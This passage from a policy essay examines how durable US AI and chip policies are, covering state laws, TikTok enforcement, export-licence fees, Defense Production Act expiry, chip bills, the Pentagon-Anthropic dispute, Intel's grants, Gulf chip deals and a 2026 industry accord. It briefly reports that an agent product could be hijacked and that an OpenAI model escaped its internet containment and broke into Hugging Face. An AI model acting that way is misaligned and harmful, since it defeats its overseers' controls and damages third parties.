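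The most developed proposal came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, the Republican who had questioned Biden's use of the DPA, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that their 269-page draft would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years and required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) adds that it would have put existing federal programmes into law. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that labour unions and consumer groups opposed the freeze, while a safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced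 AI.

In late November 2026, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which has contested every federal attempt since the December order, was still arguing that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The argument is right about presidents acting by order but too sweeping about agencies, because an agency's rule can override state law if Congress has given the agency power over the subject. No existing statute, however, clearly gives a federal agency that power over the safety of frontier models.

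These state laws have the best record of any measure discussed here, because opponents in Congress and the White House tried to remove them and failed. Legal form was only one of their advantages. Republican governors and attorneys general objected to losing their states' powers, and Congress could not agree on a federal replacement. The laws are also fairly mild. The leading developers already published similar safety documents, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. A law that forced developers to delay or change their models would have faced more determined opposition.

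### A year without enforcement of the TikTok law

Even a law passed by a large majority in Congress depends on the president to carry it out. In April 2024 Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app's American business by 19 January 2025. If it didn't, American companies could not distribute TikTok or host its data after that date. The law passed as part of a package, by 360 votes to 58 in the House and 79 to 18 in the Senate, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it two days before the deadline.

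On the first day of his second term, Trump ordered the Attorney General not to enforce the TikTok divestiture law for 75 days. He extended the pause four times. ByteDance gave up control in a deal that closed on 22 January 2026, just over a year after the law's deadline.

Congress had allowed the president to grant a single extension of up to 90 days if he certified that there was a path to a sale, significant progress towards it and binding legal agreements to complete it. Trump did not use this provision, and in January 2025 he could not have shown that such agreements existed.

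Trump's defenders could cite *Heckler v. Chaney* and prosecutors' long-standing freedom to choose their cases. Attorney General Pam Bondi went further in letters to companies such as Apple and Google, writing that shutting TikTok down would interfere with the president's duties in national security and foreign affairs. She also told them that they had not broken the law and that the government was giving up any claims against them.

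The opposing argument starts from the president's constitutional duty to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". Prosecutors can decline a case because it is weak or because they lack staff, but here the president suspended an entire law because he disagreed with its result. In 1838 the Supreme Court rejected the claim that the duty to execute laws includes a power to forbid their execution. The statute's narrow extension further weakens Trump's position, since Congress would hardly have set conditions for a 90-day delay if the president could take a year without meeting any. Bondi's promise of immunity is even harder to defend as a choice of enforcement priorities, because it was meant to protect companies from later administrations too.

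The critics have the better argument, but it had little practical effect because few people could show that the delay had injured them, and Congress never acted to end it.

The law nevertheless had effects that an announcement like BIS's would have ended at once. The fine was $5,000 for each user, and TikTok had about 170 million American users:

$5,000 × 170 million = $850 billion

Apple and Google therefore kept TikTok out of their app stores until 13 February 2025, more than three weeks after Trump's order, and restored it only after receiving assurances from Bondi. ByteDance also had to keep negotiating, because its legal position in the United States depended on temporary orders. It eventually kept just under 20 per cent of the new company. Some members of Congress doubted that the deal met the law's conditions, particularly because ByteDance still licensed its recommendation algorithm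 to the new owners. Still, Trump arranged a sale despite opposing a ban, which he would have had much less reason to do if the requirement had come from an executive order.

If Congress had written the reporting duty into law, Trump could not have revoked it on his first day, but BIS could have stopped sending out questions, and the Justice Department could have ignored companies that failed to report. The DPA's maximum fine of $10,000 would also have been too small to make any frontier developer report. To keep companies reporting under a hostile administration, the law would have needed penalties large enough that companies would fear enforcement by the next administration, or an enforcer outside the president's control. California's law has such an enforcer in the state's attorney general.

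### The ban on licence fees

Unlike the TikTok law, which required private companies to act, a provision of ECRA (50 U.S.C. 4815) restrains the government. It forbids any fee in connection with the submission, processing or consideration of an export licence application. The administration nevertheless asked for 15 per cent of revenue when it licensed the H20 and MI308.

The arrangement has some possible defences. The companies would owe money only on sales made after they received their licences, so the payment was arguably not a charge for considering an application. They had also agreed to pay, and BIS can attach conditions to licences. The Constitution separately forbids taxes on goods exported from any state, but chips shipped from Taiwan to China might fall outside that ban.

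Accepting these defences would leave the statute with very little effect. If BIS can avoid the ban by collecting the money after approval, it can charge any exporter any amount. The companies' consent means little when the government can refuse the licence. "In connection with" is also a broad phrase, and a payment that secured a licence seems connected with the decision to grant it. On the constitutional point, the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exporters in 1998 because it depended on the value of the cargo rather than the cost of the service. A share of revenue has the same weakness, at least for goods that leave from the United States.

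ECRA's fee ban is one of its few provisions specific enough to meet the test that Changji, the Xinjiang spinning company, failed in 2022. But Nvidia and AMD, the obvious plaintiffs, wanted the licences, and opponents of the sales could not show an injury.

For the H200, the administration instead collected its 25 per cent as a tariff, under a separate statutory power to tax imports that affect national security, so the charge was formally neither a licence fee nor an export tax. The ban may therefore have influenced how the government collected the money, but it did not prevent the collection.

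### How laws end without a vote

A statute with an expiry date is much easier to end, because either house can let it lapse by doing nothing. To keep it, supporters have to win votes in both houses and get the president's agreement.

Congress has extended parts of the Defense Production Act (DPA) at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Most of the act's powers expired on 30 September 2025 without an extension, and the government shut down the next day because Congress had not agreed on funding. Congress restored the powers when it ended the shutdown on 12 November.

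| Law | New expiry date of the DPA's main powers |
|---|---|
| Defence act for fiscal 2019 | 30 September 2025 |
| Stopgap funding act, November 2025 | 30 January 2026 |
| Defence act for fiscal 2026, December 2025 | 30 September 2026 |
| Stopgap funding act, September 2026 | 11 December 2026 |

The last date comes from the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a 2 August draft of the September act. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the Senate passed the act 90–6 and the House 370–48. In October, after the earlier expiry date had passed, Trump used the DPA to increase oil production (Jeyaretnam, 2026, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*). On 5 December, the DPA powers were six days from expiring.

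Section 705 of the DPA, the power to demand information, can expire, unlike four other sections of the act. If Trump had kept Biden's order and BIS had completed its rule on quarterly reports, the deadline of 15 October 2025 would have fallen during the lapse, and BIS would probably have had no power to enforce it. The act does protect some existing government commitments. Haynes Boone advised that agencies could not give new contracts priority during the lapse but could arguably place new orders under contracts that already had it. A company with a report due in October would not have had such a contract.

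Hardly anyone in Congress wanted the DPA to end. A bill to extend it to September 2031 passed its House committee by 41 votes to none in April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). By mid-August, nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. An expiry date can therefore endanger even a popular law, because disputes over other issues can hold up its renewal.

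An expiry date also gives opponents a chance to demand changes. The House bill would allow the president to use the Defense Production Act's priority powers only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. Members who disliked Biden's use of section 705 for AI could seek a similar restriction on requests for information. For supporters, the purpose of expiry dates is to make Congress review broad powers that it might otherwise forget.

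The COINS Act also expires after seven years unless Congress renews it, according to *COINS Act* (2026), an article on Military.com. Congress will therefore need to vote again by December 2032 to keep the investment controls.

### The chip bills

Many members of Congress have wanted to put chip controls into law, partly to stop the administration from trading them away. None of the four main bills had become law by early December 2026.

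| Bill | What it would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Make chip makers serve American customers before China and other countries of concern | Passed the Senate within the defence bill in 2025; dropped from the final text |
| Chip Security Act | Require ways to check where exported chips are, and reports of smuggling | Approved by a House committee; in a package of amendments to the Senate's 2027 defence bill |
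| AI OVERWATCH Act | Give Congress 30 days to block licences for AI chips | Approved by a House committee, 42–2; in the same Senate package |
| Remote Access Security Act | Give BIS express power over the use of controlled chips through the internet | Passed the House, 369–22, in January 2026 |

The GAIN AI Act came closest to becoming law. Its sponsors attached it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades and which presidents are reluctant to veto. In October 2025 the Senate passed the bill with the Act in it. But the two houses have to agree on a final version, and negotiators removed the Act after lobbying by the White House and Nvidia, Lawfare reported, so its opponents did not need to win a public vote on it.

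The administration then adopted part of the idea in its January 2026 H200 rule, which protects supply to American customers. The Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) said that the rule incorporated the core principles of the GAIN AI Act, which Banks, an Indiana Republican, had sponsored. That was a real gain for the bill's supporters, but BIS can repeal the rule without asking the public or Congress.

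Something similar happened with remote access. The House had voted overwhelmingly to give BIS clear power over rented computing, and on 12 November 2026 a group of senators wrote to ask the Commerce Department to close the gap, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). BIS released its rule four days later. It did not have to wait for the new power because the rule controls the sale of chips rather than their use. But that choice lets operators argue that BIS has stretched ECRA, and the bill would remove that argument.

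These concessions can make a statute harder to pass. Once BIS has acted, members of Congress who cared mainly about the policy have less reason to spend time on a bill, and the White House can argue that legislation is unnecessary. Only members who worry about a future reversal still have a strong reason to press for a law.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress 30 days to review planned sales, but Congress could block a licence only by joint resolution, which a president who wanted the sale would probably veto. Congress has a similar procedure for foreign arms sales and has never stopped one that way. The review would still force the administration to disclose sales in advance, whereas the public learned the details of the 2026 approvals only months later.

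Banks's office also said the AI OVERWATCH Act would codify the controls in the January rule. A later president would then need Congress to relax them. But the rule also loosened the policy on the H200, so some opponents of H200 sales might hesitate to write the rule into law.

In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a group of export-control bills with support from both parties. Bloomberg Law's *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026) predicted objections from the White House and industry. In July, the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and a third bill on chipmaking equipment would go into a package of amendments to the Senate's defence bill. Forkast later reported that the package included all three and that the Senate Armed Services Committee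 had approved the defence bill by 18 votes to 9.

*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate's had got only as far as committee. The chip bills therefore still had to get through the kind of negotiation that removed the GAIN AI Act a year earlier. Their supporters are in a somewhat better position this time, because the House committee has backed all three bills and the licensing records have embarrassed the administration.

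### Thresholds that go out of date

A common objection to putting AI controls into statute is that Congress moves too slowly for the technology. Any threshold it sets may soon cover too many models or miss dangerous ones, and changing that threshold takes another act of Congress, whereas BIS can rewrite an export limit in weeks.

The objection has real force. DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024 used 37 billion parameters at a time and 14.8 trillion training tokens. The usual approximation gives:

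6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 = about 3.3 × 10^24 operations

DeepSeek's V3 competed with leading American models of the time, but its training compute was only a thirtieth of the 10^26-operation threshold in Biden's order and California's law. It was also about a third of the level at which the Treasury's current regulations prohibit American investment. Unless one of the rules on military or surveillance uses applied, an American investing in DeepSeek would only have had to notify the Treasury.

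Congress avoided this problem in the COINS Act by leaving the numbers to the Treasury. According to *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026), which reproduces the department's announcement, the act names five sectors, including AI and semiconductors, and lets the Treasury Secretary set the technical parameters for each. The Secretary can also add technologies after consulting congressional committees and taking public comment. Ten months after the act passed, the Treasury proposed two changes that did not require another vote in Congress: adding biotechnology and prohibiting investment in Chinese developers of any AI system, whatever its size.

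California put more of the detail in the law itself. SB 53 fixes the 10^26 threshold but requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the main definitions every year, starting in 2027. These updates take effect only if the legislature adopts them. This is slower than the Treasury's method, but officials who dislike the law cannot weaken it by changing the threshold themselves.

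Delegation also carries legal risk. Federal courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes in 2024, so Congress has to state plainly which decisions it is delegating. The COINS Act does this for technical parameters, but BIS had no comparable provision to support its proposed reporting rule.

Speed is therefore a weak reason to avoid legislation altogether, but a good reason not to fix every number in the text. It is harder to decide how much freedom to give the officials who set the numbers. A future Treasury Secretary could use the same power to define prohibited AI systems so narrowly that the prohibition covered almost no investment. The Secretary could not abolish the programme this way, but might leave very little of it to enforce.

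## Whether contracts and voluntary agreements held better

When a president stops enforcing a statute, often nobody has the right to sue, but if the government breaks a contract, the other party can claim compensation. Between 2024 and 2026, officials and AI companies signed agreements ranging from a $200 million defence deal to a one-page statement of good intentions, and a court would enforce only some of them.

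### How far a contract binds the government

A federal contract requires an exchange of promises, usually including payment, and an official with the authority to make the contract. A company that relies on an official who lacks that authority generally has no claim, even if it acts in good faith. Since 1887 the Tucker Act has let companies sue the government for breach. Larger claims go to the Court of Federal Claims, which can order the government to pay but usually can't order it to do what it promised.

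The right to terminate for convenience lets the government end a contract without showing that the company did anything wrong. The military needed this power so that it could stop buying weapons when a war ended. If the government ends a $200 million contract after $30 million of work, it pays for that work, a reasonable profit on it, and the cost of winding down. It does not pay the profit the company expected on the other $170 million. A company can challenge the termination by proving bad faith or an abuse of discretion, but few succeed.

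The government can also change the law in a way that defeats its own contract. In *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), a merchant bought silk from the Army. Another federal agency then stopped the railways from carrying silk, and the price fell before it arrived. The Supreme Court refused to award damages because the embargo applied to everyone, and the government as a seller was no more responsible for it than a private seller would have been. A company with a federal contract that depended on shipping chips abroad would face the same problem if BIS banned such exports generally.

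Judges also presume that the government keeps its sovereign powers, such as taxing and regulating, unless a contract surrenders them "in unmistakable terms". A company can still recover damages, as in *United States v. Winstar* (1996). In the 1980s regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones. In return, the buyers could count supervisory goodwill, roughly the amount by which the failing bank's debts exceeded its assets, towards the capital they had to hold. Congress restricted this in 1989, and regulators seized two of the three banks in the case for having too little capital.

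The court held, by seven votes to two, that the government was liable. Four justices reasoned that the presumption did not apply because the banks wanted only compensation and were not trying to stop Congress from changing the law. Three others thought it applied but found the promise clear enough. Glendale Federal, the bank that regulators had not seized, won $909 million at trial in 1999. An appeals court threw out that award, and Glendale eventually won about $381 million, 15 years after Congress had changed the law.

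A contract can therefore make a reversal expensive without preventing it. The right to compensation also belongs to the company, which loses nothing if officials abandon a safety condition it disliked, and members of the public generally cannot sue in its place. Contracts are therefore better at preserving limits a company wants to impose on the government than duties the company would be glad to lose.

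The main AI agreements differ widely in what either side could do about a breach:

| Agreement | Form | Remedy if one side walks away |
|---|---|---|
| Testing of new models, from 2024 | Voluntary agreements | None of practical use |
| Pentagon and Anthropic, 2025 | Paid agreement for AI services | Money for breach |
| Intel's factory grants, 2024 | Funding agreement under a statute | Money for breach; the government could reclaim grants |
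| Chips for the Gulf, 2025 | Diplomatic frameworks and export licences | None in court for a licence that BIS withholds |
| Industry accord, September 2026 | Signed public statement | None in the accord |

### Why the testing agreements lasted

On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements together with its British counterpart. Testers examined one model from each company by the end of that year.

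The agreements continued after Trump revoked Biden's order and the institute became CAISI. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report.

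In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to give CAISI early access to their models. Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had by then renegotiated their agreements to fit the priorities of Trump's AI Action Plan. Five major developers now had agreements, up from two under Biden, but Meta was not among them.

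These agreements had little legal protection. The Commerce Department could have ended them with a letter, and a developer could have stopped sharing its models without paying a fine. They lasted because both sides benefited. Developers received free testing by people with access to classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, as well as some goodwill in Washington. The government learned about new models without having to defend a regulation. The reporting duty also gave officials information, but Republicans had promised to end it.

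The agreements are also less burdensome for developers than the duty was. They cover models that are nearly ready rather than plans for training, and a developer can withhold a model from the testers if it expects a bad result.

Nobody in the administration seems to have tried seriously to end the testing, or CAISI itself. The testing's survival still shows that an agreement can last through a change of president if both sides find it useful and are willing to rewrite it.

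### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a much harder test, because the company tried to hold the government to limits that the government wanted to remove. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's main model, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The companies whose platforms carried Claude for the Pentagon had to accept Anthropic's usage policy. By January 2026 that policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits depended entirely on the contract, because Anthropic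 had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

The Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's limits on the use of Claude for some time. It gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and did not describe the limits as a security risk. But in autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform, it told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered similar wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions.

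Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI can do with information about Americans when they wrote existing surveillance law. Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" at a meeting on 24 February 2026, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon.

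The Pentagon had a reasonable argument in principle that Congress and the president decide what the military may do, and that a commander can't easily plan around a supplier's private rules. Anthropic was refusing to sell its product for two purposes, which is a narrower position than claiming to decide military policy. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

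Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on 27 February to accept or be designated a supply-chain risk, a label the government usually applies to companies linked to foreign adversaries. He also warned that he might use the DPA, the statute behind the reporting duty, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous to the military and the second that it was essential.

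Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that defence contractors could not do any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

#### Two designations, two courts

The Pentagon then relied on two different procurement laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. Section 3252 of Title 10 applies to the Pentagon's national security systems. Section 4713 of Title 41 comes from a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing. Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts:

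| Date in 2026 | Court | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court, California | Blocks the section 3252 designation for the time being |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Refuses to pause the section 4713 designation |
| 27 August | District court, California | Rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upholds the section 4713 designation, 2–1 |
| 13 October | D.C. Circuit | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

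Hegseth's ban covered all business with Anthropic, but the government narrowed its position once it had to defend the section 3252 designation in court. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, from the law firm Wiley, the Justice Department said that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. It said they could even use Claude under a general licence to write software for a Pentagon security system, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to.

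Lin ruled in August that Trump and Hegseth had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond first. She also held that Hegseth had exceeded his powers under section 3252. The government justified its three actions solely with a four-page memo, written after two of them. The memo relied on a claim, which the government had since retreated from, that Anthropic had backdoor access to its models once the military had installed them. The government's remaining argument was that it could not "trust" the company. Lin found this implausible, because the Pentagon had kept negotiating with Anthropic straight after the ban and the government was discussing using Anthropic's Mythos model in sensitive work.

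A month later the D.C. Circuit ruled very differently under the other statute. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao found "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, while Judge Karen Henderson dissented. MeriTalk reported that in April the same judges had weighed what they called a contained financial harm to one company against having judges manage military technology "during an active military conflict".

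The two rulings concern different laws, so one does not cancel the other. In practice the second matters more to the Pentagon, because it keeps Claude out of Pentagon systems and contractors' defence work. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer had ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 2 September.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive. By 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

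#### What the contract could and could not protect

Neither court had to decide whether the Pentagon had broken its contract. Anthropic's lawyers accepted at a hearing in May that the government could stop buying the model, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose any supplier. Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, noted that the Pentagon had used a rarely invoked statute instead of ending its purchases in the ordinary way.

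The contract worked in one respect. Trump had deleted the reporting duty on his own authority, but Hegseth needed Anthropic's agreement to delete the two limits. When Anthropic refused, he could end the relationship but could not lawfully claim that it had accepted the new terms.

But the limits applied only to Claude. The Pentagon could still buy a model without them, and by Hegseth's account it had many willing suppliers. A usage limit in a contract is therefore a weak way to control what a government does with AI, unless several leading developers insist on the same one. Anthropic's experience makes that less likely, because even if Anthropic wins every remaining appeal, other companies have seen that refusing a change of terms can cost much more than the contract was worth.

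### How Intel's grants became shares

Intel had a firmer claim on the government's money than Anthropic. Congress had provided subsidies for American chip factories in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. In November 2024 Biden's officials signed an agreement to give Intel up to $7.86 billion for factories in four states. They hurried to sign such awards before leaving office, partly because a signed award is harder to cancel than a planned one. In March 2025 Trump urged Congress to abolish the programme.

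By August 2025 the government had paid Intel $2.2 billion in grants. On 7 August Trump called for the resignation of Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, over his past investments in China. They met four days later, and on 22 August Intel and the government announced a new deal. The government would pay the remaining $5.7 billion of the grants, along with $3.2 billion from a separate programme to make secure chips for the military. In return it would receive 433.3 million new shares, or 9.9 per cent of the company.

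| | Agreement of November 2024 | After August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | In stages, as Intel met project milestones | Remaining $5.7 billion at once |
| What the government receives | A share of unexpectedly high profits | Shares in Intel |
| Power to reclaim money already paid | Yes | Removed |
| Limits on dividends and buying back shares | Yes | Some remain |

The government paid $20.47 a share, while Intel's shares closed that day at $24.80:

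433.3 million × ($24.80 − $20.47) = about $1.9 billion

Existing shareholders therefore gave up something valuable in exchange for money that Intel already had a conditional right to receive. Administration officials argued that taxpayers deserved a return on such a large subsidy, and many people who disliked Trump's methods agreed. Some lawyers doubted that the CHIPS Act allowed the government to take shares.

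If Trump had refused to pay, Intel could have sued for breach, and the reasoning in *Winstar* would have helped. But Glendale waited 15 years for its money, and Intel was losing billions of dollars a year. It also needed the president's goodwill on tariffs and export licences. Nvidia and AMD had come under similar pressure earlier that month and agreed to give the government a share of their revenue from China.

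The new deal also benefited Intel by removing the milestones attached to its grants. Intel had fallen years behind on its Ohio factories and might have missed some of the milestones. The public had been paying for them, but once Intel and the government both wanted to drop them, nobody else had a contractual right to object.

The agreement was still more durable than the AI rules. Trump could not cancel it by signing an order, the change required Intel's consent, and Intel kept the money. As a new safeguard, the government also took an option to buy another 5 per cent of Intel cheaply if the company gave up majority ownership of its chip factories within five years. The option makes selling the factories costly for Intel's future managers, whoever is president.

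### Chip deals with the Gulf

The AI Diffusion Rule would have set country limits for both the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. On 13 May 2025, the day BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, Nvidia said it would sell 18,000 of its latest Blackwell chips to Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. In Abu Dhabi two days later, when companies would have had to start complying with the rule, Trump announced a huge data-centre campus. G42, an Emirati AI company, would build it, and American companies would operate much of it.

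Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. If each had the computing power of a B200, the total would be:

500,000 × 36,000 = 18,000,000,000 TPP a year

That is almost 23 times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed a middle-tier country over three years. The comparison somewhat overstates the change, because the rule would have let approved American cloud companies build in the Emirates outside the country's ordinary limit.

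Both governments described the arrangement as a partnership. The Emirates promised to invest in the United States and to align its security rules with American ones to stop chips from reaching China. Saudi Arabia signed a memorandum on AI with Washington in November 2025. Neither document is a treaty or gives a company the right to import a chip. Exporters still needed licences, which BIS can refuse, suspend or revoke.

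Deliveries therefore lagged behind the announcements. The first licences under the Emirati deal came in October 2025 and covered American companies' projects. In November the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each, subject to security and reporting conditions. G42's allowance was about a third of the annual share Reuters had reported for it in May.

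The deals let officials set conditions for a particular buyer, such as G42, whose earlier links with Chinese suppliers had worried Washington. A single limit for more than a hundred countries could not do that. But the AI Diffusion Rule had also left room to negotiate, since a government could double its country's limit by making security commitments. Under the rule, a country that could not reach a deal would still have known its limit. Under the deals, Gulf buyers depended on terms that the two governments had largely kept private, and other countries could not tell what they would have to offer to get the same treatment.

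The Gulf deals' promises of future supply are no firmer than the licences behind them. A later president could stop new shipments in a day, and no Emirati company could make BIS issue a licence by suing for breach of the partnership. What has already been built and shipped would be harder to reverse. American companies will have spent billions on data centres in Abu Dhabi, and chips already running there will stay unless their owners agree to move them. Tightening the terms later would mean a dispute with a close partner and with some of the largest companies in America.

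### The industry accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology executives signed a one-page statement at the White House. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives the statement's title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Amodei signed for Anthropic and Jensen Huang, then chief executive, for Nvidia. The other four were Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and xAI's founder, Elon Musk.

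Each company promised four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do, during training and in use, in areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. They should also keep it from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
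- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. They accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, but did not say when.

Trump compared the accord to a constitution and called it "morally binding", but Kanchwala (2026) noted in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it creates no legally binding rules. The accord would also be very hard to present as a contract, because the government paid nothing for the promises and took on no duty in exchange. The companies choose their own auditors, who report to the board and not to officials, whereas Biden's reporting duty required companies to send test results to the government.

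Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump planned to name someone to oversee the accord and that he suggested a committee of about ten people. But earlier that day Trump had promised never to stifle the technology's growth, which gave the companies little reason to fear punishment. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

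Supporters could argue that common standards are valuable in an industry whose leaders disagree sharply about safety. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press (Rugaber and colleagues) that the accord tried to balance regulation with room for innovation. But Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objected that the accord lets the companies define the scope of their own oversight. This is a serious weakness, because a company could satisfy the text with a narrow audit of a few controls. Several of the practices were already in place, and Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, pointed out that existing safeguards had failed. An OpenAI model had bypassed the system meant to keep it off the internet, then broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing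 AI models.

The accord resembles an earlier set of promises. In July 2023 seven companies made voluntary commitments to Biden, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Eight more joined that September. Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023) says the promises included internal and external testing before release, protection against insider threats and sharing information about risks. All of the six companies in the 2026 accord except xAI had made these earlier commitments.

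The 2023 promises had no legal force, so there was nothing to formally repeal. The companies had said they intended to keep them until regulations on the same subjects took effect. Three years later, Trump was asking most of the same companies to promise outside testing again. The new version is more specific about who inside a company should check the controls, but less specific about reporting the results to the government.

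Other laws could give parts of the accord some force. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it could pursue a developer that advertised an independent audit but never commissioned one. A promise of "robust" controls is much harder to prove false. California's SB 53 offers a more direct route. If a company writes the accord's outside audits into the safety framework the law requires it to publish and then skips them, the state's attorney general can seek a fine.
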